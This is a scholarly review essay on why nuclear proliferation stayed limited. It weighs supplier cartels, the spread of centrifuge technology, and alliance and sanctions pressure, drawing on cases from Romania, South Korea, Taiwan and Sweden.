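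To recover the plutonium, Romania also needed hot cells, shielded chambers for handling used fuel. American officials were discussing contracts for these by 1976, partly because they feared a European supplier would sell them anyway. When Jimmy Carter became president in 1977, Romania expected stricter American terms and turned to France. A French firm sold it the hot cells in 1978, at a lower price and with less intrusive inspections. Romania bought no more nuclear technology from the West after that. Its scientists used the hot cells to extract some plutonium in 1985, but they had no plant that could produce it on an industrial scale.

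Ceaușescu fell in December 1989, and the new government chose a purely civilian program. Gheorghe argues that it had little alternative, because the Canadian reactors were unfinished, Romania could not get fresh fuel for its research reactors, and it could not turn a laboratory into a reprocessing plant without foreign help. She also cites a 1996 trade journal report that over 80 percent of the program's planned suppliers had left the nuclear business.

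The shortage of technology was real, but it is hard to say how much the suppliers' group contributed to it. France sold the hot cells after helping to write the group's guidelines, in the kind of competition the guidelines were supposed to end. Gheorghe writes that Romanian leaders feared full-scope safeguards above all, but the group did not require these until 1992, while the NPT, which Romania had signed in 1968, already did. Supply also falls when companies leave the nuclear business, even without a cartel. The project had also lost its most committed supporter when he died.

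### Kroenig's twelve recipients

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, used data on every state from 1945 to 2000 to test whether foreign help usually makes a difference, which case studies cannot show. He counted only "sensitive" assistance: help with designing or building a weapon, a significant quantity of weapon-grade material, or help with an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could make such material. This assistance gives the recipient a proven design and experienced advisers. When China provided Pakistan with enrichment technology in the early 1980s, for example, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was working. Assistance also saves money, and it can save enough time to present opponents with a finished plant.

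Kroenig found twelve recipients of sensitive nuclear help. Three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, were among the nine states that acquired nuclear weapons in those years, and another, North Korea, tested a device in 2006. After he controlled for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and type of government, a state that had received such help was about eight times as likely to acquire nuclear weapons in a given year as a similar state that had not, an increase of 711 percent. Among the 18 states that already had a weapons program, the increase was 338 percent. The second figure is more useful here because all the states compared were trying to acquire weapons.

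The result depends on very few countries. Kroenig reports in a note that it holds if any one of China, Israel or Pakistan is removed, but loses statistical significance if any two are. His measure of help is also a simple yes or no. He attributes Egypt's failure to its inability to get substantial help, although his list of recipients includes Egypt, for French help with reprocessing in 1980.

He also found no sign that ordinary reactor sales spread weapons. States that had received help with a reactor were, if anything, less likely to acquire a bomb. This supports the suppliers' decision to concentrate on enrichment and reprocessing and leave the reactor trade open. But it fits poorly with Gheorghe's account of India, whose test led to the suppliers' group. India is not among Kroenig's twelve recipients of sensitive assistance, so by his standard it built its bomb without such help.

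The list also shows that sensitive trade continued after the group formed, since eight of the twelve recipients got their first help in 1975 or later. France, Italy and West Germany, all members by 1977, began helping Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil and Egypt between 1975 and 1980. Every new recipient after 1980 got its help from China or Pakistan, which were outside the group at the time. This is roughly what one would expect if the group took some years to restrain its own members and never restrained anyone else. *Market of Doom*, a book-length version of Gheorghe's argument, gives Brazil and Iraq as examples of latecomers who met coordinated refusal, but on Kroenig's evidence both had got some sensitive help before that.

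The suppliers' motives are a more serious problem for a theory about market share. At a Carnegie Endowment event, Kroenig argued that states give sensitive nuclear help to countries that share an enemy with them. The Soviet Union helped China to limit the American role in Asia, France helped Israel because Egypt was meddling in Algeria, and China helped Pakistan because it was worried about India. According to his article, recipients often paid little or nothing. An agreement to stop commercial undercutting would not have removed these motives. Gheorghe's emphasis on great-power rivalry explains the Soviet case better than her emphasis on sales does, since Moscow was itself supposed to be thwarting proliferation.

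Kroenig found the largest effect for domestic industrial capacity, not imports. States that made their own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity were about thirty times as likely to acquire nuclear weapons as less industrialized states. He regards this as support for a supply-side explanation because it concerns what states are able to build, but export controls can do little to limit a state's existing industry.

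### Was it the group?

Gheorghe calls the suppliers' group "highly effective" from the start and quotes the analyst Mark Hibbs, who wrote that the superpowers "cooperated without interruption" in running it. Yet the full group went more than thirteen of the sixteen years in her second period without meeting, and Stewart calls the group in those years an "incomplete regime". When Britain wanted common controls on centrifuge components in 1981, it took the proposal to the Zangger Committee instead. The committee could cover only equipment specially designed for nuclear use, so it adopted only narrow measures.

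Members could still follow the published guidelines without meeting, and they may well have done so for whole plants. But Gheorghe describes a cartel stricter than the real group. She writes that a single member's opposition stops a transfer, but opposition did not stop Russia's sales to India or China's to Pakistan. She also says the members agreed to ban sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants after the discovery of Iraq's program in 1991, but they kept the old appeal for restraint.

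The most important refusals of the 1970s resulted from American pressure on individual sellers. France dropped its plans to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan after pressure from Washington, which also pressed South Korea. Such pressure still counts as limiting supply, and it fits her idea of a thwarter. These cases make the supply view more convincing as a claim about a powerful government stopping a few critical sales than as one about a group's rules.

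Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, questions whether even this explains the trend. More treaties, norms and American threats of sanctions followed the NPT, so the decline in weapons programs may reflect a growing set of rules against proliferation that has little to do with the number of great powers. Suppliers may also have learned the risk of sharing technology freely from India's test. If so, they would be reluctant to sell such plants again even if the great powers fell out.

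Gheorghe accepts that the IAEA, the NPT and the suppliers' group worked as a "trio", but calls the group "the key instrument". She argues that other measures, such as sanctions and bombing, fail against a state that can buy what it needs. This is a good argument that denial was necessary, but it does not show that denial was the main reason the number of nuclear states stayed low. Her counts cannot show this either, because all three institutions and the superpower détente affected the same countries in the same years. Kroenig found NPT members less likely to acquire weapons in every version of his analysis, though states that do not want a bomb are the most likely to join.

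Her answer to the two clearest failures, Iran and North Korea, is less persuasive. Both got enrichment technology from Pakistan, and she takes this as a sign of the group's strength because they had to go outside it. But Pakistan had that technology to sell partly because the suppliers had not controlled the components it bought from their companies in the 1970s, and the group could not discipline Pakistan when it became a supplier itself in the 1990s.

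### A prediction for a divided world

Unlike its rivals, the theory predicts that as American dominance gives way to competition among several great powers, the cartel will weaken, suppliers will start to undercut each other again, and more states will acquire nuclear weapons or come close. Gheorghe thought in 2019 that this had begun, citing the dispute over India's membership of the group and China's reactor sales to Pakistan.

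Gheorghe expected Saudi Arabia to benefit most. It had bought a research reactor from Argentina in 2015 and wanted power reactors and enrichment technology. France, South Korea, China, Russia and the United States were interested in selling to it. The United States had asked some buyers to give up enrichment and reprocessing, and Russia preferred to own and run the reactors it built abroad, but China had not said whether it would set comparable conditions. She predicted that the United States and Russia would relax their terms to avoid losing the contract to China.

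Early suggested that a sharp rise in weapons programs and in sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology within ten to twenty years would favor her theory over his alternatives. That period ends between 2030 and 2040, so the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is preliminary. So far it supports the prediction of weaker cooperation among suppliers better than the prediction of more proliferation. Members of the group share less information as their relations worsen, though they still agree on technical changes to the lists. In September 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned that the drivers of proliferation were accelerating "while the guardrails against it are falling", according to nuclear-news' *IAEA General Conference opens amid growing nuclear proliferation concerns* (2026). But the world still has nine nuclear states, the same number as in 2014.

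Saudi Arabia remains the case to watch, and doubts about supplier restraint now extend to the United States as well as China. The title of the Arms Control Association's *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker?* (2026), published in November, links the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2011 criteria for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to the US–Saudi nuclear deal. Those criteria are voluntary and have depended on the largest powers' willingness to lose a sale. If Washington set them aside for a favored customer, France and South Korea would have little reason to apply them to their own customers.

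## The view that technology spreads and controls lose their force

The case for supplier restraint assumes that a government must import some of what it needs to make fissile material. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who once advised the State Department, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that this stopped being true decades ago. He concentrates on the basic gas centrifuge of the 1960s, which he thinks nearly every state could now build without foreign help or any material that export controls could block. If he is right, the number of nuclear states has stayed low mainly because of what governments want, and refusing to sell them equipment cannot keep it low for long.

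### How the barrier fell

Few countries could once contemplate the effort of enriching uranium. The wartime gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge employed some 12,000 people at its peak, Kemp writes, and by 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant could fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator. Kemp put its price in 2014 at as little as $20 million.

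Much of the knowledge needed to build centrifuges was already public. Gernot Zippe, a scientist taken prisoner by the Soviet Union during the war, worked there on problems that the Manhattan Project's centrifuge researchers had failed to solve. He later brought the results to an unclassified project at the University of Virginia. According to Burr's (2015) introduction to a set of declassified papers, the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1960 and 1961 to keep further research secret. John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that this would work but thought it "worth trying". British experts argued that people could use the published research to build inefficient centrifuges, and that even these could make highly enriched uranium.

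A government that wants a few bombs can tolerate inefficiency that would be a serious fault in a plant that has to sell reactor fuel at a competitive price. The machine such a government needed therefore stayed much the same, while machine tools and engineering skills spread around the world for reasons unconnected with weapons. Kemp dates the disappearance of the barrier to the 1970s and 1980s. Gheorghe credits the suppliers' cartel with slowing the spread of weapons in those same years, so the two explanations compete directly.

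### Twenty countries and 21 programs

Kemp's evidence is mostly historical. In an MIT News interview, *3 Questions*, he says he studied 21 centrifuge programs and spoke to technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. The article refers to twenty countries, so presumably one of them had two programs. According to Nextgov's *Expert*, Kemp found that fourteen countries had obtained centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", resources he thinks many or most developing countries could now match.

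In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, gives a different number. He reports that thirteen of the twenty countries had no outside help and that several others could have managed without it. The two figures are probably consistent, because one measures how little a country spent and the other whether it worked alone. A small team may still have had some foreign advice. Neither figure shows how many countries went on to run large plants. Italy and Sweden, for example, developed centrifuges independently but do not enrich uranium today.

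Kemp also draws on studies that the American and British governments once kept secret. Burr describes a February 1960 study by Union Carbide, which managed Oak Ridge for the US government. The company estimated that a highly industrial country such as Sweden could produce highly enriched uranium with centrifuges in about 5 years, an intermediate country such as Israel or Brazil in about 6.5, and a non-industrial one such as Cuba or Egypt in about 8. The gap of only three years between the most and least industrial countries supports Kemp. But Union Carbide assumed that Cuba or Egypt would get help from a highly industrial country, and thought they would struggle to keep the plant completely secret. For those countries, Kemp's argument depends on how far their industry has developed since.

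### Why small plants are hard to find

The low technical barrier matters more because other governments cannot count on detecting a centrifuge plant in time to stop it. Union Carbide estimated that a small centrifuge plant would need about four megawatts of electricity, compared with hundreds or thousands for gaseous diffusion, so it could look like an ordinary small factory. The conference paper *The gas centrifuge and the nonproliferation of nuclear weapons* describes secret centrifuge plants as "virtually impossible to detect with technical intelligence tools".

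Suspicious purchases abroad often reveal a secret nuclear program, but a government that makes its own machines from ordinary goods leaves no such evidence. The countries best able to do without imports would therefore also be the hardest to detect. Because a government might get past export controls unnoticed, leaving diplomats no chance to respond, Kemp wants more than better controls. He would put more effort into reducing the threats that make states want a bomb, and into norms that would shame a leader who sought one.

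Detection is still possible, however. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, notes that a building full of centrifuges gives off heat, which probably helped analysts find a secret North Korean plant at Kangson. Governments also have to act on what they find. Sokolski, in *Moving Beyond Pretense*, writes that the United States held intelligence about A. Q. Khan without acting on it. Khan was the Pakistani metallurgist who stole centrifuge designs and later sold the technology abroad.

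If such plants were so cheap and easy to hide, we might expect more of them to have been discovered by now, if only through defectors or accidents. Jenkins counts nine states known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining the NPT, and says that all but Iraq and Syria gave it up well short of a weapon. The count evidently leaves out North Korea, which left the treaty. Either few governments have wanted a secret plant, as Kemp believes, or building one is harder than he thinks.

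### Bad management in Iraq and Libya

*Botching the Bomb* (Hymans 2012) argues that building a bomb has become harder, though not because of the machines. Countries came to need more time, even though the spread of nuclear knowledge should have shortened the work. All seven countries that launched dedicated weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, three had succeeded by 2012, in about 17 years on average, six had failed, and Iran's program was unresolved. If the six failures had fallen at random among the sixteen projects other than Iran's, the chance of all six being in the later group would be about 1 in 95. The slowdown is probably real, but these numbers are not enough to establish its cause.

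Hymans gives export controls only part of the credit for the slowdown because they became formidable in the 1990s, at least twenty years after it began. He does not think money explains it either, since China built a bomb soon after a famine, while Iraq and Libya had oil wealth and failed. In his view, most of the later projects belonged to states with weak institutions, whose rulers managed scientists through fear and greed. A weapons project needs many highly trained people to cooperate and solve unfamiliar problems, but people who fear their superiors tend to avoid decisions, hide problems and blame one another.

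Iraq is Hymans's main example. In the mid-1980s Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took control of the program. He set scientists against one another and made them repeat work that others had finished. According to a Carnegie Endowment review of Hymans's work (2013), he also abruptly dropped the enrichment method Iraq had been developing and switched to centrifuges. In 1987 Kamel asked Mahdi Obeidi, the head of the centrifuge team, how long the first machine would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so and answered one. Kamel gave him 45 days, and the costly rotor cracked on its first test run. Iraq had made no weapons-grade uranium after ten years and $1 billion.

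Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, makes a related argument in her book *Unclear Physics*. According to the summary in Arms Control Today's *November 2016 Books of Note* (2016), Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi weakened their state institutions to secure their own power, and so lost the ability to manage their weapons programs or even follow their progress. Asmussen, in *Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer*, a review of the book, notes that both programs had ample money and foreign assistance. Libya bought everything Khan's network offered, but Hymans writes that inspectors who arrived after Gaddafi gave up the project in 2003 found much of it still in its packing crates.

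The two scholars disagree about how close Iraq came to building a nuclear weapon. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq "almost managed it" while Libya did not come close, according to the Wilson Center's *Unclear Physics*. Hymans considers Iraq's near success a myth and says the program had crumbled from within before the Gulf War. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, bad management delayed Iraq but might not have stopped it, and the war came just in time. Anything else that had slowed the program, including export controls, would then deserve some of the credit.

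Hymans's theory also has trouble explaining some of the successful weapons programs. Stalin and Mao treated people harshly, so he has to argue that their physicists kept enough independence to do good work. That independence is hard to judge without being influenced by the knowledge that the bombs worked. North Korea is a more difficult case. In 2012 Hymans could point out that its first test had fizzled and its second had not worked properly, but it has since set off much larger explosions under one of the most coercive governments in the world.

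### When foreign help slows a program

A government that can't develop centrifuges itself might hope to buy the technology. Kroenig found that states receiving sensitive help were much more likely to get nuclear weapons, but Montgomery argues that such help can also hold a program back. Equipment and drawings do not include what he calls tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire only through practice. A buyer without that skill cannot easily tell why a machine keeps failing. A buyer that also lacks the industry the designers took for granted depends on its supplier for replacement parts.

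Khan's network spread centrifuge technology, but Montgomery concludes that this spread slowed proliferation. Khan had stolen incomplete and inaccurate plans for a centrifuge that its European developer, Urenco, had already abandoned. Pakistan dropped its own plan for a simpler machine in favor of the stolen design. By Kemp's estimate, the resulting design took six years to complete, while countries that developed simple centrifuges themselves needed two on average. Iran and Libya later bought the same difficult design, along with some used and broken parts. Because the programs shared components, Western intelligence agencies also learned what to look for.

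This may be too strong. A country that asks for help usually has weaker industry to begin with, so Pakistan might also have needed more than two years for a simple machine. Some buyers also did better than others. North Korea chose a better Pakistani design than Iran and Libya had, and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Whether people came with the equipment partly explains the apparent conflict with Kroenig's result. Pakistan had Chinese technicians, whereas Khan's customers often got only equipment and drawings.

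### From a centrifuge to a weapons program

Several of the countries that developed centrifuges on their own were advanced industrial economies. Kemp responds that they used only a small part of their resources. But a small team in Sweden could also rely on nearby machine shops, universities and experienced engineers that its budget did not include. Oelrich and Barzashka, in *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*, agree that the technology has spread, but claim more cautiously that "even moderately technically advanced nations" can build and operate centrifuges.

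The presentation *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* contradicts Kemp about the countries that have worried suppliers most. It concludes that Pakistan, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges on their own and turned to illicit or questionable purchases abroad. Kemp could reply that they bought because buying looked quicker. Montgomery partly supports this, since he thinks such governments wanted a shortcut and lacked confidence in their own industry. But they knew that industry better than outsiders did, so their doubts may have been justified.

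A government that has built a working centrifuge is also still far from having a working plant. Union Carbide noted in 1960 that nobody was known to have run even two centrifuges connected together, although it expected engineers to solve the problem. Kemp's average of two years covers only the development of a simple machine. A government then has to make many of them, keep them running together, and turn the uranium into a weapon. By the 1990s, American intelligence agencies had estimated from North Korea's plutonium that it had one or two bombs, but Hymans takes the failed test of 2006 as proof that the country had no working weapon.

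Kemp does not propose abolishing controls. He accepts that they force governments to develop centrifuges themselves and spend time solving the resulting problems. He also thinks they help keep high-performance centrifuges and other routes to the bomb out of reach. His most important concession is that in Libya, and possibly Iraq, a lack of technology may have made the program's internal weaknesses worse. A frightened and divided team may be unable to work around a missing part that would not stop a well-run one.

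Kemp expects badly run states to be "a small subset of future proliferators". That may underestimate their importance. Hymans observes that most states that have sought the bomb since the mid-1960s have been developing countries, and Montgomery cites research showing that personal dictatorships are more likely to seek one and less likely to succeed. Badly run states may therefore be a small share of the states that could build centrifuges but a large share of those that try to build a bomb. Controls could still be useful against these states, even if Sweden or Italy could ignore the controls.

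### Printers, AI and satellites

New manufacturing tools might remove what remains of the barrier, but Montgomery expects them to make little difference overall. Additive manufacturing, or 3-D printing, builds parts from easily copied digital files and could make a secret program less dependent on imported components. But printers are slow, have trouble with large parts and still need skilled people to prepare and finish the work. Engineers also know less about how printed parts behave than how conventional parts do. Some of the necessary powders are already export-controlled, and ordering them could alert investigators. If Kemp is right that ordinary machine tools are good enough, a printer adds even less.

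AI could help a weapons program develop centrifuge parts faster, and it could help inspectors identify the places that make them. Satellites and drones let outside analysts find hidden sites, but they also show governments which buildings need better camouflage. Montgomery expects each side to adapt to the other, as suppliers did when they tightened export controls after discovering Iraq's program and Khan's network. But his evidence on AI dates from 2020 and 2021, and the technology has improved enormously since. An AI system that could help an inexperienced team work out why its machines kept failing would weaken the tacit knowledge barrier that much of his argument depends on.

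## The view that alliances and sanctions, more than denial, ended weapons programs

If ordinary engineers can build centrifuges, as Kemp argues, some capable countries must have gone without the bomb for reasons other than a shortage of parts. Many political scientists argue that American security guarantees, or promises to defend weaker states, made those states want a bomb less and gave Washington something to withdraw if they tried to build one. South Korea and Taiwan provide the best evidence for this view. Sweden had no formal ally, so its case tests how far the view applies outside formal alliances.

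### South Korea looks for plutonium

In 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that Asian allies should do more of their own fighting, a policy known as the Nixon Doctrine. Early the next year he decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea. President Park Chung-hee objected strongly. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) cites research that identifies this decision as a major catalyst for Park's nuclear program. North Korean commandos had raided Park's official residence in 1968, and in 1971 Nixon began his opening to China without consulting Park. Park came to fear that the United States would abandon South Korea if wider American interests required it.

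South Korea needed plutonium for a bomb program, but a 1956 agreement barred it from reprocessing American fuel without American consent. In January 1972 it asked two American companies and a Japanese one about reprocessing technology, but American opposition ended the attempt. It approached France in May. In 1973 it also began pursuing Canadian power reactors that run on natural uranium, and a research reactor of the type that supplied the plutonium for India's test. *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024) traces these negotiations through Korean and American archives. The French atomic commission signed a memorandum with Seoul in October 1974, and a French company contracted to build a reprocessing plant in April 1975.

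Park authorized work on a weapon in December 1974, under the name Project 890. American officials had begun to suspect him that summer. A November report for Kissinger warned that South Korea could have a weapon by 1980 if it violated safeguards. In January 1975 a study by several intelligence agencies concluded that South Korea could have nuclear weapons and missiles to carry them within ten years. According to Burr, the study was still classified in 2017, and its conclusion is known from a State Department cable sent in March 1975.

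South Korean officials insisted that the French plant was for training and research. When their ambassador said it was too small to matter, American officials replied that it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of continuous operation, two and a half times the IAEA's "significant quantity". The ambassador conceded that this was "devastating". His government still refused to cancel the plant, and asked why Washington objected to it when Japan was buying a much larger one from France.

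### The retreat of 1976

In *Korean Reprocessing*, a memo to Kissinger dated November 18, 1975, Habib and Lord (1975) proposed telling Seoul that it would lose $249 million in American credits for its second power reactor if it went ahead with the reprocessing plant. They thought that the Koreans were partly bluffing and that Seoul expected Washington to back down. They expressly ruled out threats to the security relationship, but did warn that the plant would strain relations overall.

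Kissinger sent more pointed instructions on December 19. In the telegram, the State Department's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975), he told the ambassador to ask whether Korea was prepared to risk the two countries' "mutuality of interest" as well as American nuclear help. On January 14, 1976, South Korea's deputy prime minister said that his government had come a "long way" toward reversing its position. According to the State Department (1976) cable reporting the conversation, he was most worried that Canada would refuse to sign its reactor agreement by the January 26 deadline. Seoul canceled the French contract that month.

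Project 890 continued until December, when Park suspended it. *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) draws on a CIA report of June 1978 to explain why. By then, the Americans had told senior South Korean officials directly that the program threatened the alliance. Park had also seen signs that the alliance was worth keeping. When North Korean soldiers killed two American officers at the border in August 1976, Washington responded more strongly than he had expected, with warships, bomber flights and a high alert.

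| Date | Step | Type of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| January 1972 | American opposition ends the first search for reprocessing technology | Denial |
| After May 1974 | Canada drops talks on the research reactor | Denial |
| Spring 1975 | South Korea ratifies the NPT to get Canadian power reactors | Condition on civilian trade |
| August 1975 | The US defense secretary discusses South Korea's defense with Park | Reassurance |
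| From September 1975 | Washington warns that reactor credits are at risk | Threat to civilian trade |
| December 1975 | France's president delays approval of the plant | Denial |
| December 1975 | Kissinger raises the two countries' shared interests | Alliance pressure |
| August 1976 | The United States responds in force to the border killings | Reassurance |
| 1976 | American officials warn that the program threatens the alliance | Alliance pressure |

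Choi and Lee conclude that Seoul gave up when it became clear that France would not fulfill the contract. In December 1975 the French company had told a Korean official that President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing was holding up approval because he doubted Korea's intentions were peaceful. This is good evidence that denial helped end the purchase, and under Gheorghe's theory it would be a case of a great power restraining a supplier. But the denial resulted largely from alliance politics. Washington was offering France help with its missiles, and Choi and Lee think this drew Giscard toward American policy. Washington has since pressed its allies in a similar way over exports of chipmaking equipment. France may not have needed much persuading. Its representative at the IAEA had told the Americans months earlier that there was little money in reprocessing sales and that France would accept cancellation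 if the company recovered its costs.

Alliance pressure explains the suspension of the weapons project better than it explains the end of the French contract. But the CIA thought that the project's poor performance and the lack of any immediate need for a bomb were also major reasons for Park's decision. The warhead group of about fifty people had made little progress and suffered from "internal squabbling and technical incompetence". Giving up such a weak program must have been easier than giving up a nearly finished bomb.

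### Carter tests the guarantee

President Carter's policy then came close to testing whether the American guarantee was what restrained Park. In January 1977, within a week of taking office, Carter ordered a plan for removing American nuclear weapons from South Korea, and he intended to withdraw ground troops as well. By May, South Korean officials and newspapers were openly discussing a national bomb, and in September missile work resumed. If the guarantee alone had restrained Park, the nuclear project should have resumed too.

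South Korea mostly did not resume its weapons program after Carter announced that he would withdraw American ground troops. In June 1978 the CIA found no evidence that it was designing a weapon or trying to acquire a reprocessing plant, although some researchers were doing related work that would keep the option open. Hayes and Moon explain that the United States had by then blocked foreign sales of such plants to South Korea, and that the United States and Canada held vetoes over the fuel from its reactors. Losing confidence in the American commitment revived South Korea's wish for a bomb, but denial made that wish hard to act on. Some of the talk of a bomb may also have been meant to press Carter to drop the withdrawal, which he suspended in 1979.

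Park was assassinated that October. General Chun Doo-hwan, who seized power in 1980, badly wanted American recognition. Hayes and Moon write that he scrapped what was left of the nuclear and missile programs in 1981, while Han's *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons* (2020) dates the closing of the institutes to 1982. In either case, the program ended when Chun needed Washington's approval for reasons largely unrelated to nuclear technology.

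### Taiwan promises to stop, repeatedly

Taiwan was at least as dependent on the United States, but it was harder to stop. In the early 1970s the CIA believed Taiwan intended to develop the ability to make and test a nuclear device. Taiwan already had a reactor like the one India used. According to the Carnegie Endowment, in 1973 it approached French and Belgian companies about a reprocessing plant, then promised to suspend the effort after American scientists and diplomats visited.

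In September 1976, Chiang Ching-kuo, then premier, pledged that Taiwan would not build facilities for reprocessing used fuel (Liao, 2016, *The position of Taiwan's military not to develop nuclear weapons stays*). Washington still confronted Taipei secretly in 1976, 1977 and 1978 over suspicious activities, including enrichment work and further attempts to buy reprocessing technology, according to a National Security Archive statement quoted by Seed Daily. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) notes that even an ally as dependent as Taiwan resisted and left Washington unsure whether it had really stopped.

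The United States broke off diplomatic relations with Taiwan in 1979 and ended their defense treaty a year later. Taiwan continued secret nuclear work in the 1980s. In January 1988 Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear engineer and CIA informant, defected to the United States with details of the program. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported in March that Taiwan had since stopped building a secret plutonium plant and shut down a large reactor under American pressure. Document titles listed in the National Archives' *ISCAP Decisions Table 2014* (2014) show that by June American officials were writing about shipping the reactor's heavy water to the United States.

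Denial had kept Taiwan from buying a plant but did not stop it from starting to build one. American pressure stopped the work after an informant revealed it. The treaty had ended, so that pressure cannot have come from a formal guarantee, but Taiwan still relied on the United States for arms and political support. Chang later said the weapons plan had put this support at risk, according to the Taipei Times article *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China*. The case is therefore better evidence that dependence can end a weapons program than that reassurance can.

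### Sweden decides without an ally

Sweden was neutral, so it had no ally that could threaten to withdraw protection. Its defense research institute began studying nuclear weapons in 1945, within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima. In 1954 the head of the armed forces publicly called for a Swedish bomb. The country had its own uranium, a strong engineering industry and plans for heavy-water reactors that could have supplied plutonium. In the late 1950s it was probably more capable of building a weapon than South Korea or Taiwan were twenty years later.

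Sweden's governing Social Democrats were divided over whether to build a nuclear bomb. The party's women's federation and the foreign minister, Östen Undén, opposed it, while Prime Minister Tage Erlander was at first sympathetic. The party settled on postponing the decision. Officially, scientists could study only how to protect Sweden against nuclear attack, but this research also taught them a good deal about weapons. The delay gave opponents time to organize and the armed forces time to work out what a bomb would cost. Because the money would have to come out of the ordinary defense budget, officers who wanted new aircraft and ships became less enthusiastic. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968.

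American supply policy also discouraged a Swedish weapons program. Washington refused to help with weapons but offered civilian technology and enriched uranium on condition that Sweden use them peacefully. Thomas Jonter's history *The Key to Nuclear Restraint* (2016) describes how this cooperation drew Sweden's nuclear industry away from the reactor design that would have served a weapons program. The policy involved some denial, but it worked mainly by making the peaceful option cheaper.

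The role of an informal American guarantee is less certain. In 1960 the US National Security Council adopted a policy of being prepared to help Sweden against a Soviet attack as part of a NATO or United Nations response. Sweden had secretly made some preparations to receive Western help. Historians disagree about how much Swedish leaders knew of the American policy, so it is unclear whether it reassured them. Swedish leaders may have assumed that NATO could not let the Soviet Union occupy Sweden. Cost and party politics seem the better supported explanations, although a government that felt less protected might have judged the cost differently. The Swedish case therefore supports the broader claim that political choices ended weapons programs, but it gives little support to the claim about alliances.

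### The states that sanctions never touch

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the threat of sanctions has deterred countries from starting weapons programs, so judging sanctions only by the countries they were imposed on, which usually carried on, is misleading. Since the late 1970s, when Congress wrote sanctions into law and the United States began to impose them regularly, governments have known that a weapons program would probably bring sanctions. Those that depended on American trade or protection had the most to lose, so they did not start one. The governments that still did were inward-looking and had little to lose, so they put up with the sanctions.

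This selection distorts the record. Suppose ten governments want a bomb. Eight depend on the United States and drop the idea because they expect sanctions. The other two go ahead, and sanctions fail to stop them. Someone who counts only the countries under sanctions will find two failures and no successes, although the threat of sanctions stopped the other eight.

Miller tests the argument with statistics on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset on American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He finds that sanctions helped reduce the number of states starting weapons programs but have been ineffective at halting programs already under way. If he is right, a government that lifts sanctions because they have failed against one country may weaken their effect on others.

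Deterrence by sanctions is hard to detect because a deterred government looks much like one that never wanted a bomb. Other restraints were also tightening in the same years, a problem that affects Gheorghe's counts too. The two case studies help because they show dependent governments giving in when the United States threatened something they valued. But Taiwan continued its program in secret, even though it was very dependent on the United States and the threat was credible by the 1980s. It may have expected not to be caught, in which case deterrence by sanctions depends partly on good intelligence.

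### Which allies can be threatened

In *Nuclear Politics* (2017), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro propose a theory of when an alliance prevents proliferation. They argue that a state builds a bomb only if it has both the willingness and the opportunity. It is willing if it faces a serious threat that no ally will reliably deal with. It has the opportunity if its enemies cannot easily attack it before the bomb is ready, either because it is strong enough to deter them or because an ally protects it.

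A threat of abandonment therefore works better on a weak ally than on a strong one. If the United States had abandoned South Korea in 1976, Park would have faced the North alone, years before he could have had a weapon. A stronger ally might survive without protection long enough to finish a bomb, and being abandoned would give it more reason to try. Its protector has to rely on reassurance instead, for example by stationing troops there. The theory fits South Korea well, since Washington combined threats with displays of commitment. But it treats a state as a single calculating actor, so it explains less about Sweden, where the argument inside one party did much to decide the outcome.

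### Threats that backfire

Ariel Petrovics, who is more skeptical of coercion, argues in *The Right Tool for the Job* that every policy has two effects on a government seeking a bomb. Sanctions or an attack make the program more costly, but they also show that the outside world is hostile, which is a reason to want a bomb. Offers of cooperation provide a benefit and suggest that the danger is smaller than the government thought.

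*Nuclear (De)Proliferation*, Petrovics's slides on the same research, reports results for states with active weapons programs between 1945 and 2012, excluding the five nuclear powers recognized by the NPT. The slides compare the odds that a program shrank or grew after each policy with the odds when other governments did nothing. A figure of 2 means the odds doubled.

| Policy | Odds that the program shrank | Odds that it grew |
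|---|---|---|
| Use of force | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Sanctions over the nuclear program | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| General economic sanctions | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Diplomatic engagement | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| Civilian nuclear cooperation | 6.4 | 5.4 |

Cooperation was followed by growth more often than sanctions were, but it did better overall because it was followed by cuts even more often. Offers of nuclear cooperation from a rival had the largest association with cuts, at 18.7, against 9.4 for growth. Sanctions from an ally had among the worst results, at 3.5 for cuts and 8.3 for growth.

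The study was not well suited to detect what happened in South Korea and Taiwan, whose histories seem to contradict that last result. It measured programs by the number and size of their enrichment facilities, but both countries sought plutonium, and South Korea gave up a plant that had not yet been built. The slides give no overall figure for military alliances. A study of active programs also cannot count the states that an alliance or the fear of sanctions kept from starting one.

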